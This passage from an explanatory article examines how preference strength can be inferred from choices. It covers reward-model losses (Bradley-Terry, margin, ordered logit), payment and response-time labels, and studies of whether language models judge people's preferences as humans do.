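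Unlike the barrier in these animations, a shopper's inattention is not visible, so an observer looking at a full shelf has little reason to suspect that the shopper missed a packet. The experiments also measure surprise rather than judgments of preference strength, so it is still unknown how much people overestimate a preference when the chooser has overlooked an option without any visible sign.

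### Does counting avoid the problem?

A heuristic that counts forgone options needs a list of them, so it has the same problem. If the observer counts the cheap packet as forgone, the count is too high. Looking for unique attributes doesn't help either, because the flashy packaging is unique to the packet she bought.

The two approaches make different errors because a simple count ignores how tempting each overlooked option would have been. Suppose the shopper overlooked ten packets of stale peanuts, each worth 3 less to her than the flashy packet would be without its packaging. An observer using inverse planning who thinks she rejected all ten becomes only 59 percent sure that she likes the packaging, compared with 86 percent for the one good packet. A count treats the ten stale packets as much stronger evidence than the one good packet. Counting therefore does worse than inverse planning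 when people overlook many options nobody would want, but better when they miss a bargain.

A heuristic could avoid the error by using only what the shopper took, but it would then miss the evidence from cases where the shopper did compare both packets and reject one.

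## Do reward models trained on comparisons learn preference strength?

Reward models learn something about preference strength from comparisons, but they mainly learn how consistently people choose one answer over another. That can differ greatly from how much the difference matters to them. Annotators see both answers, so overlooked options are less of a problem than they were for the peanut shopper. The harder problem is that large datasets usually contain only one choice per pair.

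### The Bradley-Terry loss

The score $r(x,y)$ that a reward model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$ serves as the answer's utility. If an annotator chooses answer $y_c$ and rejects answer $y_r$, the gap between the scores is

$$\Delta = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

The two-option logit rule gives this choice the probability $1/(1+\exp(-\Delta))$, or $\sigma(\Delta)$ for short. Developers train the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms:

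$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 when the model scores both answers equally, 0.31 when it scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, and 0.05 when it scores the chosen answer 3 points higher. If it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31.

Each training step raises the gap in proportion to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the probability the model gives to the option the annotator rejected. This probability is 0.50 for a gap of 0, 0.27 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 3, so pairs that the model already confidently ranks as the annotator did have little effect.

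Some datasets rank more than two answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report on Meta's language models, describes how annotators sometimes edited their chosen answer to improve it. This gave three answers, ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen, rejected. A developer can split such a ranking into three pairs and add up their Bradley-Terry losses.

The alternative is to fit the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices from a shrinking set. The annotator picks the best of three answers by the logit rule, then the better of the remaining two:

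$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probability is $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$ and the loss is 0.72. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives a loss of $0.31 + 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.75$. The pairwise loss is slightly higher because it treats the three comparisons as independent, which leaves some probability for cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) that a ranking can't contain. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a proof that the two methods estimate the same underlying scores. Plackett-Luce also assumes IIA, so near-duplicate answers can distort it.

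### How strength gets into the scores

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 75 choose the first. The average loss is then

$$-0.75 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.25 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75$, at a gap of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. This is the logarithm of the odds, so with enough repeated choices, minimising the loss recovers the same gap as the logit rule.

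With only one choice per pair, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the chosen answer's score rises further above the other's. A network that could memorise every pair separately would push all these gaps towards infinity. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that this doesn't normally happen because networks give similar scores to similar answers.

For example, suppose a dataset has 100 prompts, each with an accurate answer and a friendlier but less accurate one. Each pair has one label, and the accurate answer wins 75 times. If the network can't distinguish the 25 exceptions from the other pairs, it fits the labels best with a reward gap of 1.10 for all 100 pairs. The 100 single choices then provide the same information as 100 choices between the same two answers. The learned gap is an average over the pairs the network treats as alike, so its accuracy depends on how well the network identifies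 which pairs are alike.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation to measure how much a model has learned about preference strength. It compares the sizes of the true and predicted utility gaps, ignoring which answer scores higher. A value of 0 means the model has learned nothing about strength, and 1 means the predicted gaps are exactly proportional to the true ones. A plain Bradley-Terry model consistently scored above 0 on artificial data with known utilities.

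They also argue that RLHF would hardly work if the learned gaps were arbitrary. This argument is weaker, because a system with only a ranking of outcomes can still do well when the outcome of each action is known.

There is similar evidence from language models. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained a small Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to a language model, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is

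$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. The training labels came from numerical quality scores, but DPO received only the winner of each pair. The gaps it learned had a correlation of 0.29 with the gaps between the original quality scores. So it learned something about strength, though not much. Those scores came from AI evaluators, so the result doesn't show how well the gaps would match human preferences.

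If annotators only compare poems with poems and programs with programs, their choices don't show whether they would value a good poem more than a good program. Any difference between the reward model's scores for the two comes from how the network happens to generalise.

### The case against choices alone

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons are the wrong kind of data for choosing between language models. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B improves the style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, A is much better overall.

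No algorithm can always find the best model from data that shows only which answer is better on each prompt. In the proof, two developers agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, so one would choose model A and the other model B. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm must give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

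The theorem assumes that comparisons contain no errors, so it doesn't contradict the result by Skalse and colleagues that errors following the logit rule can reveal preference strength. Whitfill and Slocum separately argue against relying on errors. Suppose one pair of answers differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, and another pair differs by dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model would learn roughly the same reward gap for both, although the second difference matters far more.

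Under the logit rule, a utility gap of 5 gives a choice rate of 99.3 percent, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent. It would take thousands of annotators per pair to detect that difference, and the difference might still not reflect how much the answers matter. If the rule includes a noise parameter $\beta$, choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap. An obvious spelling mistake has a small utility gap but a high $\beta$, because few people miss it. It could therefore produce more consistent choices than a subtle medical error that annotators often overlook.

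Whitfill and Slocum also show that training trades some prompts off against others. In one DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27 percent of the prompts they tracked ended with a higher loss than at the start. This shows that the choice of which prompts to sacrifice matters, but not that training sacrificed the wrong ones.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, with five annotators per pair. The annotators said that naming an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing an answer. In one pair with a high amount, one answer explained common data structures and the other was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low amount, both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more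 formal.

If an annotator would pay $w$ to move from answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the new loss is

$$(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w)^2$$

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss has a target gap for each pair, $w$, at which it is lowest. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough of this data, the best model according to the learned rewards is also the one the developer prefers. The proof assumes that payments measure value accurately and that an extra dollar is always worth the same. In practice nobody paid anything, and the researchers divided each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation. Doing so removes differences in how people use money as a scale, but also any real difference in how much they care.

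They tested the idea in three experiments, using a version of DPO with the new loss.

In the first, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Payments were right in 44 of these and choices in 16, with both counted as right if the annotator considered the models equally good. This is the most direct evidence that payments contain useful information about preference strength, because the annotators stated the overall preferences that the methods were meant to predict.

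The second experiment used a reward model to simulate the annotators. Training on exact reward gaps produced answers with an average reward about 50 percent higher than training on the winner alone. After 2,000 steps it had already passed ordinary DPO's result at 14,000 steps. But the simulated annotators reported every gap without error, so the gains from these perfect strength labels may not carry over to human ones.

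The third experiment used the real payments to train a chatbot:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

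Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI system, judged importance and separated substance from style. Training on payments improved results on important differences and worsened them on style, which fits the argument well. The gains are small, though. Whitfill and Slocum describe the last row as almost 55 percent more wins, but both models lost more than nine times out of ten.

Some of the researchers' evidence against the Bradley-Terry model is weaker than it looks. They count it against the model that payments don't follow a logistic distribution, but the model assumes that distribution for the errors people make on a given pair, not for the gaps in value across thousands of different pairs. They also report that a model trained on payments predicts new payments with 56 percent lower squared error than one trained on choices. That comparison favours the model trained on payments unless the researchers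 first put both models' gaps on the same scale, because gaps learned from choices are measured relative to the noise in those choices, not in money.

Kaufmann and colleagues disagree with Whitfill and Slocum less than the two papers' claims suggest. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe the preference strength learned from choices as indirect, often weak, and dependent on the model's assumptions. Their artificial data couldn't reveal the problem with the spelling mistake, because they generated the choice errors from the same utility gaps that the model was meant to recover.

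### Asking for grades

A cheaper alternative to payments is to ask annotators whether an answer is slightly better, better or much better. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites earlier work in which graded comparisons gave better results than ungraded ones. It is hard to decide how the grades should affect the loss.

*Llama 2* (2023), the report on an earlier Meta model, subtracts a margin $m$ from the gap:

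$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

One version set the margin to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a larger margin, the chosen answer has to outscore the rejected one by more to reach the same loss.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by the grade instead:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

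This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. It also changes how votes add up, in a way that depends on the weights the developer chose. Suppose 75 annotators find the first answer slightly better and 25 find the second much better. The plain loss gives the first answer a lead of 1.10. The scaled loss gives each side a total weight of 75, so the gap is zero. With weights of 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3, the first answer leads by $\ln(75/50) = 0.41$.

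A third method turns each grade into a probability $p$, called a soft label:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

If "better" means $p = 0.85$, the model learns from one pair as if 85 out of 100 annotators had chosen that answer.

These three methods are heuristic adjustments. Like the weighted feature model of candy choices, they give a visible feature of the response a fixed effect, without saying how an annotator arrives at a grade. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, start from a model of the annotator instead. In their ordered logit model, we can think of the annotator as perceiving the true gap plus a random error and choosing a grade according to where the result falls among several thresholds. With thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, the probability of grade $k$ is

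$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)$$

For the top grade, the first term is 1. A perceived gap between $-\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_1$ counts as a tie. The loss is $-\log P(k)$, and training fits the thresholds along with the rewards. This is inverse planning applied to grading, since it uses the grade to infer the gap that probably produced it.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and an annotator grades an answer "better", the middle of the three grades. The reward model currently gives that answer a reward 1 higher than the other answer's. The probability of this grade is $\sigma(2) - \sigma(0.5) = 0.881 - 0.622 = 0.258$, and the loss is 1.35. The table compares the five losses, and its third column shows how strongly each one raises the gap between the two rewards in the next training step.

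| Loss | Value | Upward pressure on the gap | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 0.27 | No limit |
| Margin ($m = 2$) | 1.31 | 0.73 | No limit |
| Scaled ($m = 2$) | 0.63 | 0.54 | No limit |
| Soft label ($p = 0.85$) | 0.46 | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Ordered logit | 1.35 | 0.50 | 2.25 |

The margin and scaled losses push the model more strongly to widen the reward gap on strongly graded pairs, but they don't specify how large the gap should be. Soft labels and the ordered logit model do, so a grade of "slightly better" can also be evidence that the gap is small. Under the ordered logit model, that grade would be very unlikely if the gap were 6, so training would reduce the gap.

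### Do grades help?

In *Llama 2*, the margin improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, especially on pairs of clearly different answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the developers later removed it because the improvements shrank as the amount of data grew.

One possible reason is that grades mostly reflect how consistently people choose one answer over the other, which a large set of choices already shows. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81 percent of the helpfulness pairs they graded "significantly better", 61 percent of those graded "slightly better" and 55 percent of those graded "negligibly better" or "unsure". Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the answers were clearly different.

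Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the same data. Annotators graded each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with no option for a tie. Most pairs had three to five annotators, whose raw agreement was moderate (0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and removed pairs with wide disagreement or an average close to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

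They scored the reward models on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of better and worse answers:

| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model already trained on ratings of single answers | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best from both starting points, beating the plain loss by about one point. Starting from a model trained on ratings helped about equally with each loss. Removing the near-ties may also have reduced the benefit of the grades, because fewer weak preferences remained to contrast with strong ones.

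Afsharrad and colleagues tested the ordered logit model against the three heuristics. They used two graded datasets, three language models and two benchmarks, making 12 comparisons. One version of their method assumes that the thresholds are symmetric, so that "much better" means the same whichever answer comes first. Another learns the thresholds for each side separately. A third, the all-threshold loss, also learns thresholds but penalises gaps on the wrong side of them without assigning probabilities to grades. These are the averages across the 12 comparisons:

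| Loss | Average score | Times best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 71.1 | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4 | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1 | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0 | 1 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 67.6 | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8 | 1 |

The best single method modelled the annotator, but the results don't clearly favour that approach. The symmetric version led the best heuristic by less than one point in three of its seven wins. The asymmetric version assumes the same kind of annotator, yet it scored below two of the three heuristics. The two versions differ by only three extra thresholds in a network with billions of parameters, so the average difference of 3.5 points between them is surprisingly large. Differences between training runs may therefore explain part of the ranking.

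The case for the ordered logit model looks stronger if the aim is to predict preference strength. On 448 new pairs, the symmetric version predicted the annotators' grade to within one step 72.5 percent of the time. To get predictions from the heuristics, the researchers fitted thresholds to the heuristics' finished reward models, and the best of these reached 48.7 percent. But always predicting a tie would probably have beaten all three heuristics, because about 55 percent of pairs in the data that Wang and colleagues collected had an average grade of "slightly better" or a tie. Fitting the thresholds after training may have put the heuristics at a disadvantage.

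Afsharrad and colleagues also found that the ordered logit model made 35 percent fewer errors on RewardBench than a plain Bradley-Terry model. When it ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two rewards was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for Bradley-Terry. The drop in errors is a real improvement, but the smaller gap could partly reflect a smaller reward scale, because multiplying every reward by 0.1 would also shrink the gap without changing any rankings.

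Learning the thresholds avoids having to decide in advance how much stronger "much better" is than "better". When the researchers shifted grades by one step to imitate badly calibrated annotators, benchmark scores hardly changed, because the thresholds could shift too. Replacing a quarter of the grades at random also had little effect on the scores.

### Comparing the comparisons

Annotators may disagree about what "much better" means but still agree on which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu and colleagues therefore propose asking for a preference over preferences. An annotator who prefers A to B and C to D also says which difference is larger. If the first one is, the loss is

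$$-\log \sigma(\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_{CD})$$

Chittepu and colleagues hold the weaker gap fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could also lower the loss by reducing that gap until D scored higher than C. This makes the method a margin loss whose margin comes from another comparison, so it belongs with the heuristics. If training could adjust both gaps, the method would be the logit rule with the two gaps as the options.

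They tested it with DPO, deriving the judgments about strength from the AI quality scores mentioned above. Another reward model then compared each trained model's answers with those of plain DPO:

| Method | Correlation with true gaps | Accuracy | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.29 | 71.2% | – |
| True gaps as margins | 0.34 | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| True gaps as scaling factors | 0.34 | 72.1% | 53.7% |
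| Preferences over preferences, random pairs | 0.36 | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Preferences over preferences, every preference used equally | 0.24 | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The last two rows differ in how the researchers paired the preferences. Random pairing makes strong preferences appear more often as the stronger of the two. Using every preference equally gives weak ones more influence. Equal use produced by far the best accuracy but the worst correlation with the true gaps, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a model has learned preference strength.

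The scaled loss, which did best for Wang and colleagues, improved the win rate least here. A second test used 5,000 comparisons and had GPT-4.1-mini judge which preferences were stronger. The random version's win rate was again 62 percent, compared with 57 percent for the version that used true gaps as margins. Neither test used human judgments of strength, so it is unclear whether people would find these questions as easy as Chittepu and colleagues expect.

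### Response times

Grades and payments require extra questions, but an annotator's decision time can be recorded without any. Psychologists often explain decision times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence much like the chooser in Gates and colleagues' model. If the utility gap is small, the noisy evidence takes longer to favour either option strongly enough for the person to choose.

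In the simplest version, the model also implies the logit rule for choices. For a gap of $\Delta$, the average decision time, as a fraction of the time for two equally good options, is

$$\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{\Delta/2}$$

| Utility gap | Chooses the better option | Relative decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

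Choice frequencies hardly change between a gap of 6 and a gap of 10, but decision time falls by 40 percent. Decision times could therefore distinguish between strong preferences when choice frequencies can't. But they don't solve the problem of the spelling mistake, because annotators would notice it and decide quickly. Annotators might even take longer over the medical advice because they want to be sure.

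People use decision times to infer one another's preferences. Gates and colleagues found that viewers inferred stronger preferences from faster choices. *It's not all about choices* describes a laboratory study in which 46 participants observed other people deciding how to divide money. In different conditions, participants saw the choices, the decision times, both or neither. When they saw the choices, they learned the other people's preferences almost as well as an ideal Bayesian observer. They also learned from decision times alone, but much less well than the ideal observer.

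The obvious way for a reward model to use response times is to assume a formula linking time to the utility gap and infer the gap from each time. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which some annotators were generally slower than others. The formula ignored those differences, and using this wrong model of the annotators was again worse than leaving out the evidence. The resulting reward model did worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model that didn't use times.

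ResponseRank assumes only that faster choices by the same annotator tend to indicate stronger preferences. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 at the end. It then fits the Plackett-Luce model to this list, scoring each comparison by the reward gap between the chosen and rejected options.

Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the model gives the faster choice a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, the scores are 2, 1 and 0 for the dummy item, and the loss is 0.72, as in the earlier ranking of three answers. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53. Because of the dummy item, training can't satisfy the order by making the slower choice's gap negative. Chittepu and colleagues avoid the same problem by holding the weaker gap fixed. When the list has only one comparison, the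 loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss.

ResponseRank models how preference strengths produce a ranking, but not how long a decision takes. It therefore falls between the heuristics and a full inversion of the annotator's decision process. On the artificial data, it matched the plain Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons. It also recovered the utility gaps better, including when the decision times came from a simulated drift-diffusion process.

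Real response times were much less useful. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, with four annotations per pair. They ranked the comparisons by response time, by the preference strength annotators stated, or by how many of the four annotators agreed. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

Response times performed poorly. The crowdworkers also had to grade and explain their preferences, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the time they took to choose. Stated strength improved the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Agreement improved it by 3.0 points, and the model that used it matched the plain model's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs.

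Agreement among annotators is a choice frequency, the same evidence a Bradley-Terry model would use if each pair had many labels. The plain model in this experiment didn't use the split among the four votes. Part of the 3-point gain may therefore come from this extra information rather than from the ranking method. A fairer test would also train a Bradley-Terry model on all four votes for each pair.

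## Do language models infer preference strength as people do?

A language model can also read a description of someone's choice and judge what it reveals about that person. The best models of 2024 ranked the candy choices by strength of preference almost exactly as people had, provided they reasoned before answering. The models were much worse at predicting what people choose.

### The candy cards again

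Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, gave five language models the 47 choices that students had sorted for Jern and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47, so the researchers showed the models two choices at a time and asked which more strongly suggested that the person liked, say, black candies. They did this for all 1,081 pairs and ranked each choice by how many comparisons it won. To match the number of students, they ran most models through all the pairs 43 times for candies and 42 times for shocks, but they ran Claude 3 Opus only five times because of the cost.

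Each model answered either directly or after being told to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives the rank correlation between each model's order and the students' average order.

| Model | Candies, direct | Candies, step by step | Shocks, direct | Shocks, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
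| Claude 3 Opus | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

None of the direct answers did as well as the simple rule described earlier, which puts the 13 cards with X in every option below the other 34 and has a correlation of 0.77. With step-by-step reasoning, four of the five models beat that rule for candies, but only GPT-4o clearly beat it for shocks.

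When the models answered directly about candies, four of the five correlated more strongly with the marginal likelihood criterion than with the students' judgments (0.77 versus 0.65 for GPT-4o). That criterion scores a choice by how improbable it was, whether or not X had anything to do with it. If all the bags are the same size, this is equivalent to counting the bags, so the models may have been doing something like counting options when they answered directly.

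With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's order for candies had a correlation of 0.95 with absolute utility and 0.94 with relative utility. For shocks, these correlations fell to 0.68 and 0.74, well below the 0.87 correlation between GPT-4o's order and the students'. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may share some heuristics with people. GPT-4o and the students do seem to share something beyond relative utility, because their correlation for shocks is still about 0.7 when we hold relative utility constant. But the students' average combines people who seemed to judge by absolute utility with people who seemed to judge by relative utility, and GPT-4o's order may reflect a similar mixture.

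### Agreeing with people and being right about them

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether the models could predict real decisions. They used 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. They compared the models' predictions with what people chose and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions correlated 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with people's choices.

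Those figures exaggerate the difference a little, because GPT-4o named one gamble per problem while the human data were percentages. But when the researchers asked it what percentage of people would choose each gamble, its estimates still had a correlation of 0.85 with the rule. Oddly, GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions matched people's choices better when the prompt described a monkey (a correlation of 0.63) than when it described a man or woman of a particular age (0.53 to 0.55).

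When the models answered directly, they were less rational but not much better at predicting people. GPT-4 Turbo predicted people best, with a correlation of 0.60. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to its direct answers, and the best-fitting theory implied that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

An observer who expects people to be more rational than they are can mistake a common choice for a sign of an unusually strong preference. Suppose one person in five is very cautious, and 90 percent of very cautious people would take $50 for sure over a 50 percent chance of $110. If 60 percent of everyone else would also take the sure money, seeing someone take it raises the probability that they are very cautious only from 0.20 to 0.27. An observer who believes that just 10 percent of everyone else would take it would put that probability at 0.69.

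The candy task can't detect this kind of error because it measures only the order of preference strengths. Two observers who assume different values of $\beta$ can agree about which of Alice's preferences is stronger but disagree about how strong each one is.

For the same reason, the candy results only weakly support the paper's claim that the models assume people are rational. Jern and colleagues found that the order produced by inverse planning hardly changed when they varied the scale of the utilities, which affects choices in the same way as varying $\beta$. A language model could therefore match that order whether it treated people as careful or careless. The evidence for exaggerated rationality comes from the gambles.

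The cards also have no right answer, since nobody recorded how much the choosers actually liked candy X. A correlation of 0.97 means that GPT-4o agreed with other onlookers, who may share its mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were. Liu's team didn't collect human predictions for their own gambles, so we don't know whether GPT-4o's errors were larger than a person's would have been.

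Researchers can measure accuracy only if they know the preferences in advance. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had fixed. Researchers could give a language model the same test and score its agreement with people separately from its accuracy.

### Making the inference explicit

If a language model's unaided guess is unreliable, it might help to make the model go through the steps of inverse planning. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, tested such a method, called LAIP. It works as follows:

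1. The language model lists possible preferences, such as "Japanese food first, then Chinese, then Mexican", and gives each a prior probability. The researchers can also set the priors to be equal.
2. The model reads a description of the person's situation, including what the person can see. For each possible preference, it estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action.
3. After the person acts, the program uses Bayes's rule to update the probability of each preference.
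4. The results become the priors for the person's next action.

Rejected actions enter at the second step, because a preference that makes them attractive leaves less probability for the action the person takes.

In the first test, GPT-4o had to infer a man's food preferences from his path through a set of rooms with three restaurants. He skips the Chinese restaurant and walks on until he can see that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that he likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. This was one of 20 possible preferences, each with a prior probability of 5 percent. LAIP raised its probability to 48.4 percent. A single prompt with step-by-step reasoning reached 11.9 percent, and a direct answer gave 1.2 percent. ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods that have a model reason repeatedly, gave 3.7 and 0.3 percent. Both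 raised the probability that he preferred Chinese food, which he ended up eating.

When the man took the same path but the Japanese restaurant was open, LAIP assigned that explanation a probability of only 0.3 percent, because someone who liked Japanese food best would have gone in. The direct answer hardly changed, at 1.9 percent.

A second test used ten paths and seven language models. This time Gelpí and colleagues compared the answers with exact Bayesian inference. They assumed that each restaurant had a 95 percent chance of being open and that the person moved at random 1 percent of the time. The table shows the correlation between each method's probabilities and the exact ones.

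| Model | LAIP | LAIP, model does the arithmetic | LAIP in one prompt | Ordinary step-by-step prompt | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
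| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – | – |

None of the results in the last two columns correlated significantly with exact inference. GPT-4o could apply Bayes's rule itself, but most of the weaker models did much worse unless ordinary code did the arithmetic. GPT-3.5 gave useful estimates of what the man would do under each preference, but lost nearly all that information when it had to combine them.

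The comparison favours LAIP because the standard is Bayesian inference, and LAIP applies Bayes's rule by design. LAIP also uses far more computation than a single prompt, since it calls the language model separately for each of 20 preferences at every step. A fairer baseline would average many direct answers. Gelpí and colleagues had no human data for this task, but they argue that LAIP probably matches human intuition because a similar Bayesian model had matched people's judgments in earlier work.

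Two other tests had known answers. On 300 questions about what someone searching an apartment was looking for, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for GPT-4 alone and 74.0 percent for people. Much of the gain came from questions in which the searcher's beliefs had changed, where LAIP scored 80.4 percent and GPT-4 alone scored 2.7 percent.

In the other, GPT-4o had to infer the food preferences of a simulated office worker from four meals. She liked Thai and Indian food, among others, but ate something else at three of the meals, for example because she was ill or in a small town with only fast food and coffee shops. LAIP gave a total probability of 0.37 to her liking Thai or Indian food, while a direct answer gave 0.05. The direct answer put 0.62 on comfort food, cheap food or simple home cooking, as if she had chosen from a full menu each time. This is the clearest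 case for reasoning explicitly about the actions a person rejected, though it involves a single simulated person.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in these two papers. The closest studies from 2026 use different tasks, so they don't show whether today's models would do better on the candy cards.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mainly on predicting what people did in economic games and how they answered surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average response fairly well but underestimated how much people differ. An observer who made the same mistake when inferring preferences from choices would treat ordinary variation as a sign of unusual preferences. The models also had to infer people's traits, but from information such as age and personality scores rather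 than from what people chose and rejected.

It isn't clear that models become less human-like as they improve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering are consistently more rational. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, and often more rational ones to questions about beliefs. Both studies concern the models' own decisions. In the gamble experiments, GPT-4o chose for itself much as it predicted others would choose, but newer models may not.

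*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models infer preference strength, although the models it uses are small and fairly old. In each of five rounds, a simulated traveller picks one of three flights and the language model has to recommend one. The traveller gives departure time, duration, number of stops and price each a weight between −1 and 1. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, agreed with an ideal Bayesian observer about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. It agreed 69 percent of the time after training on the flights the travellers actually preferred, and 84 percent after training on the observer's recommendations, even though those recommendations were sometimes wrong about the traveller.

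Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced the task and the trained models in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models without such training often rely on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

### Surface features, memory or inference?

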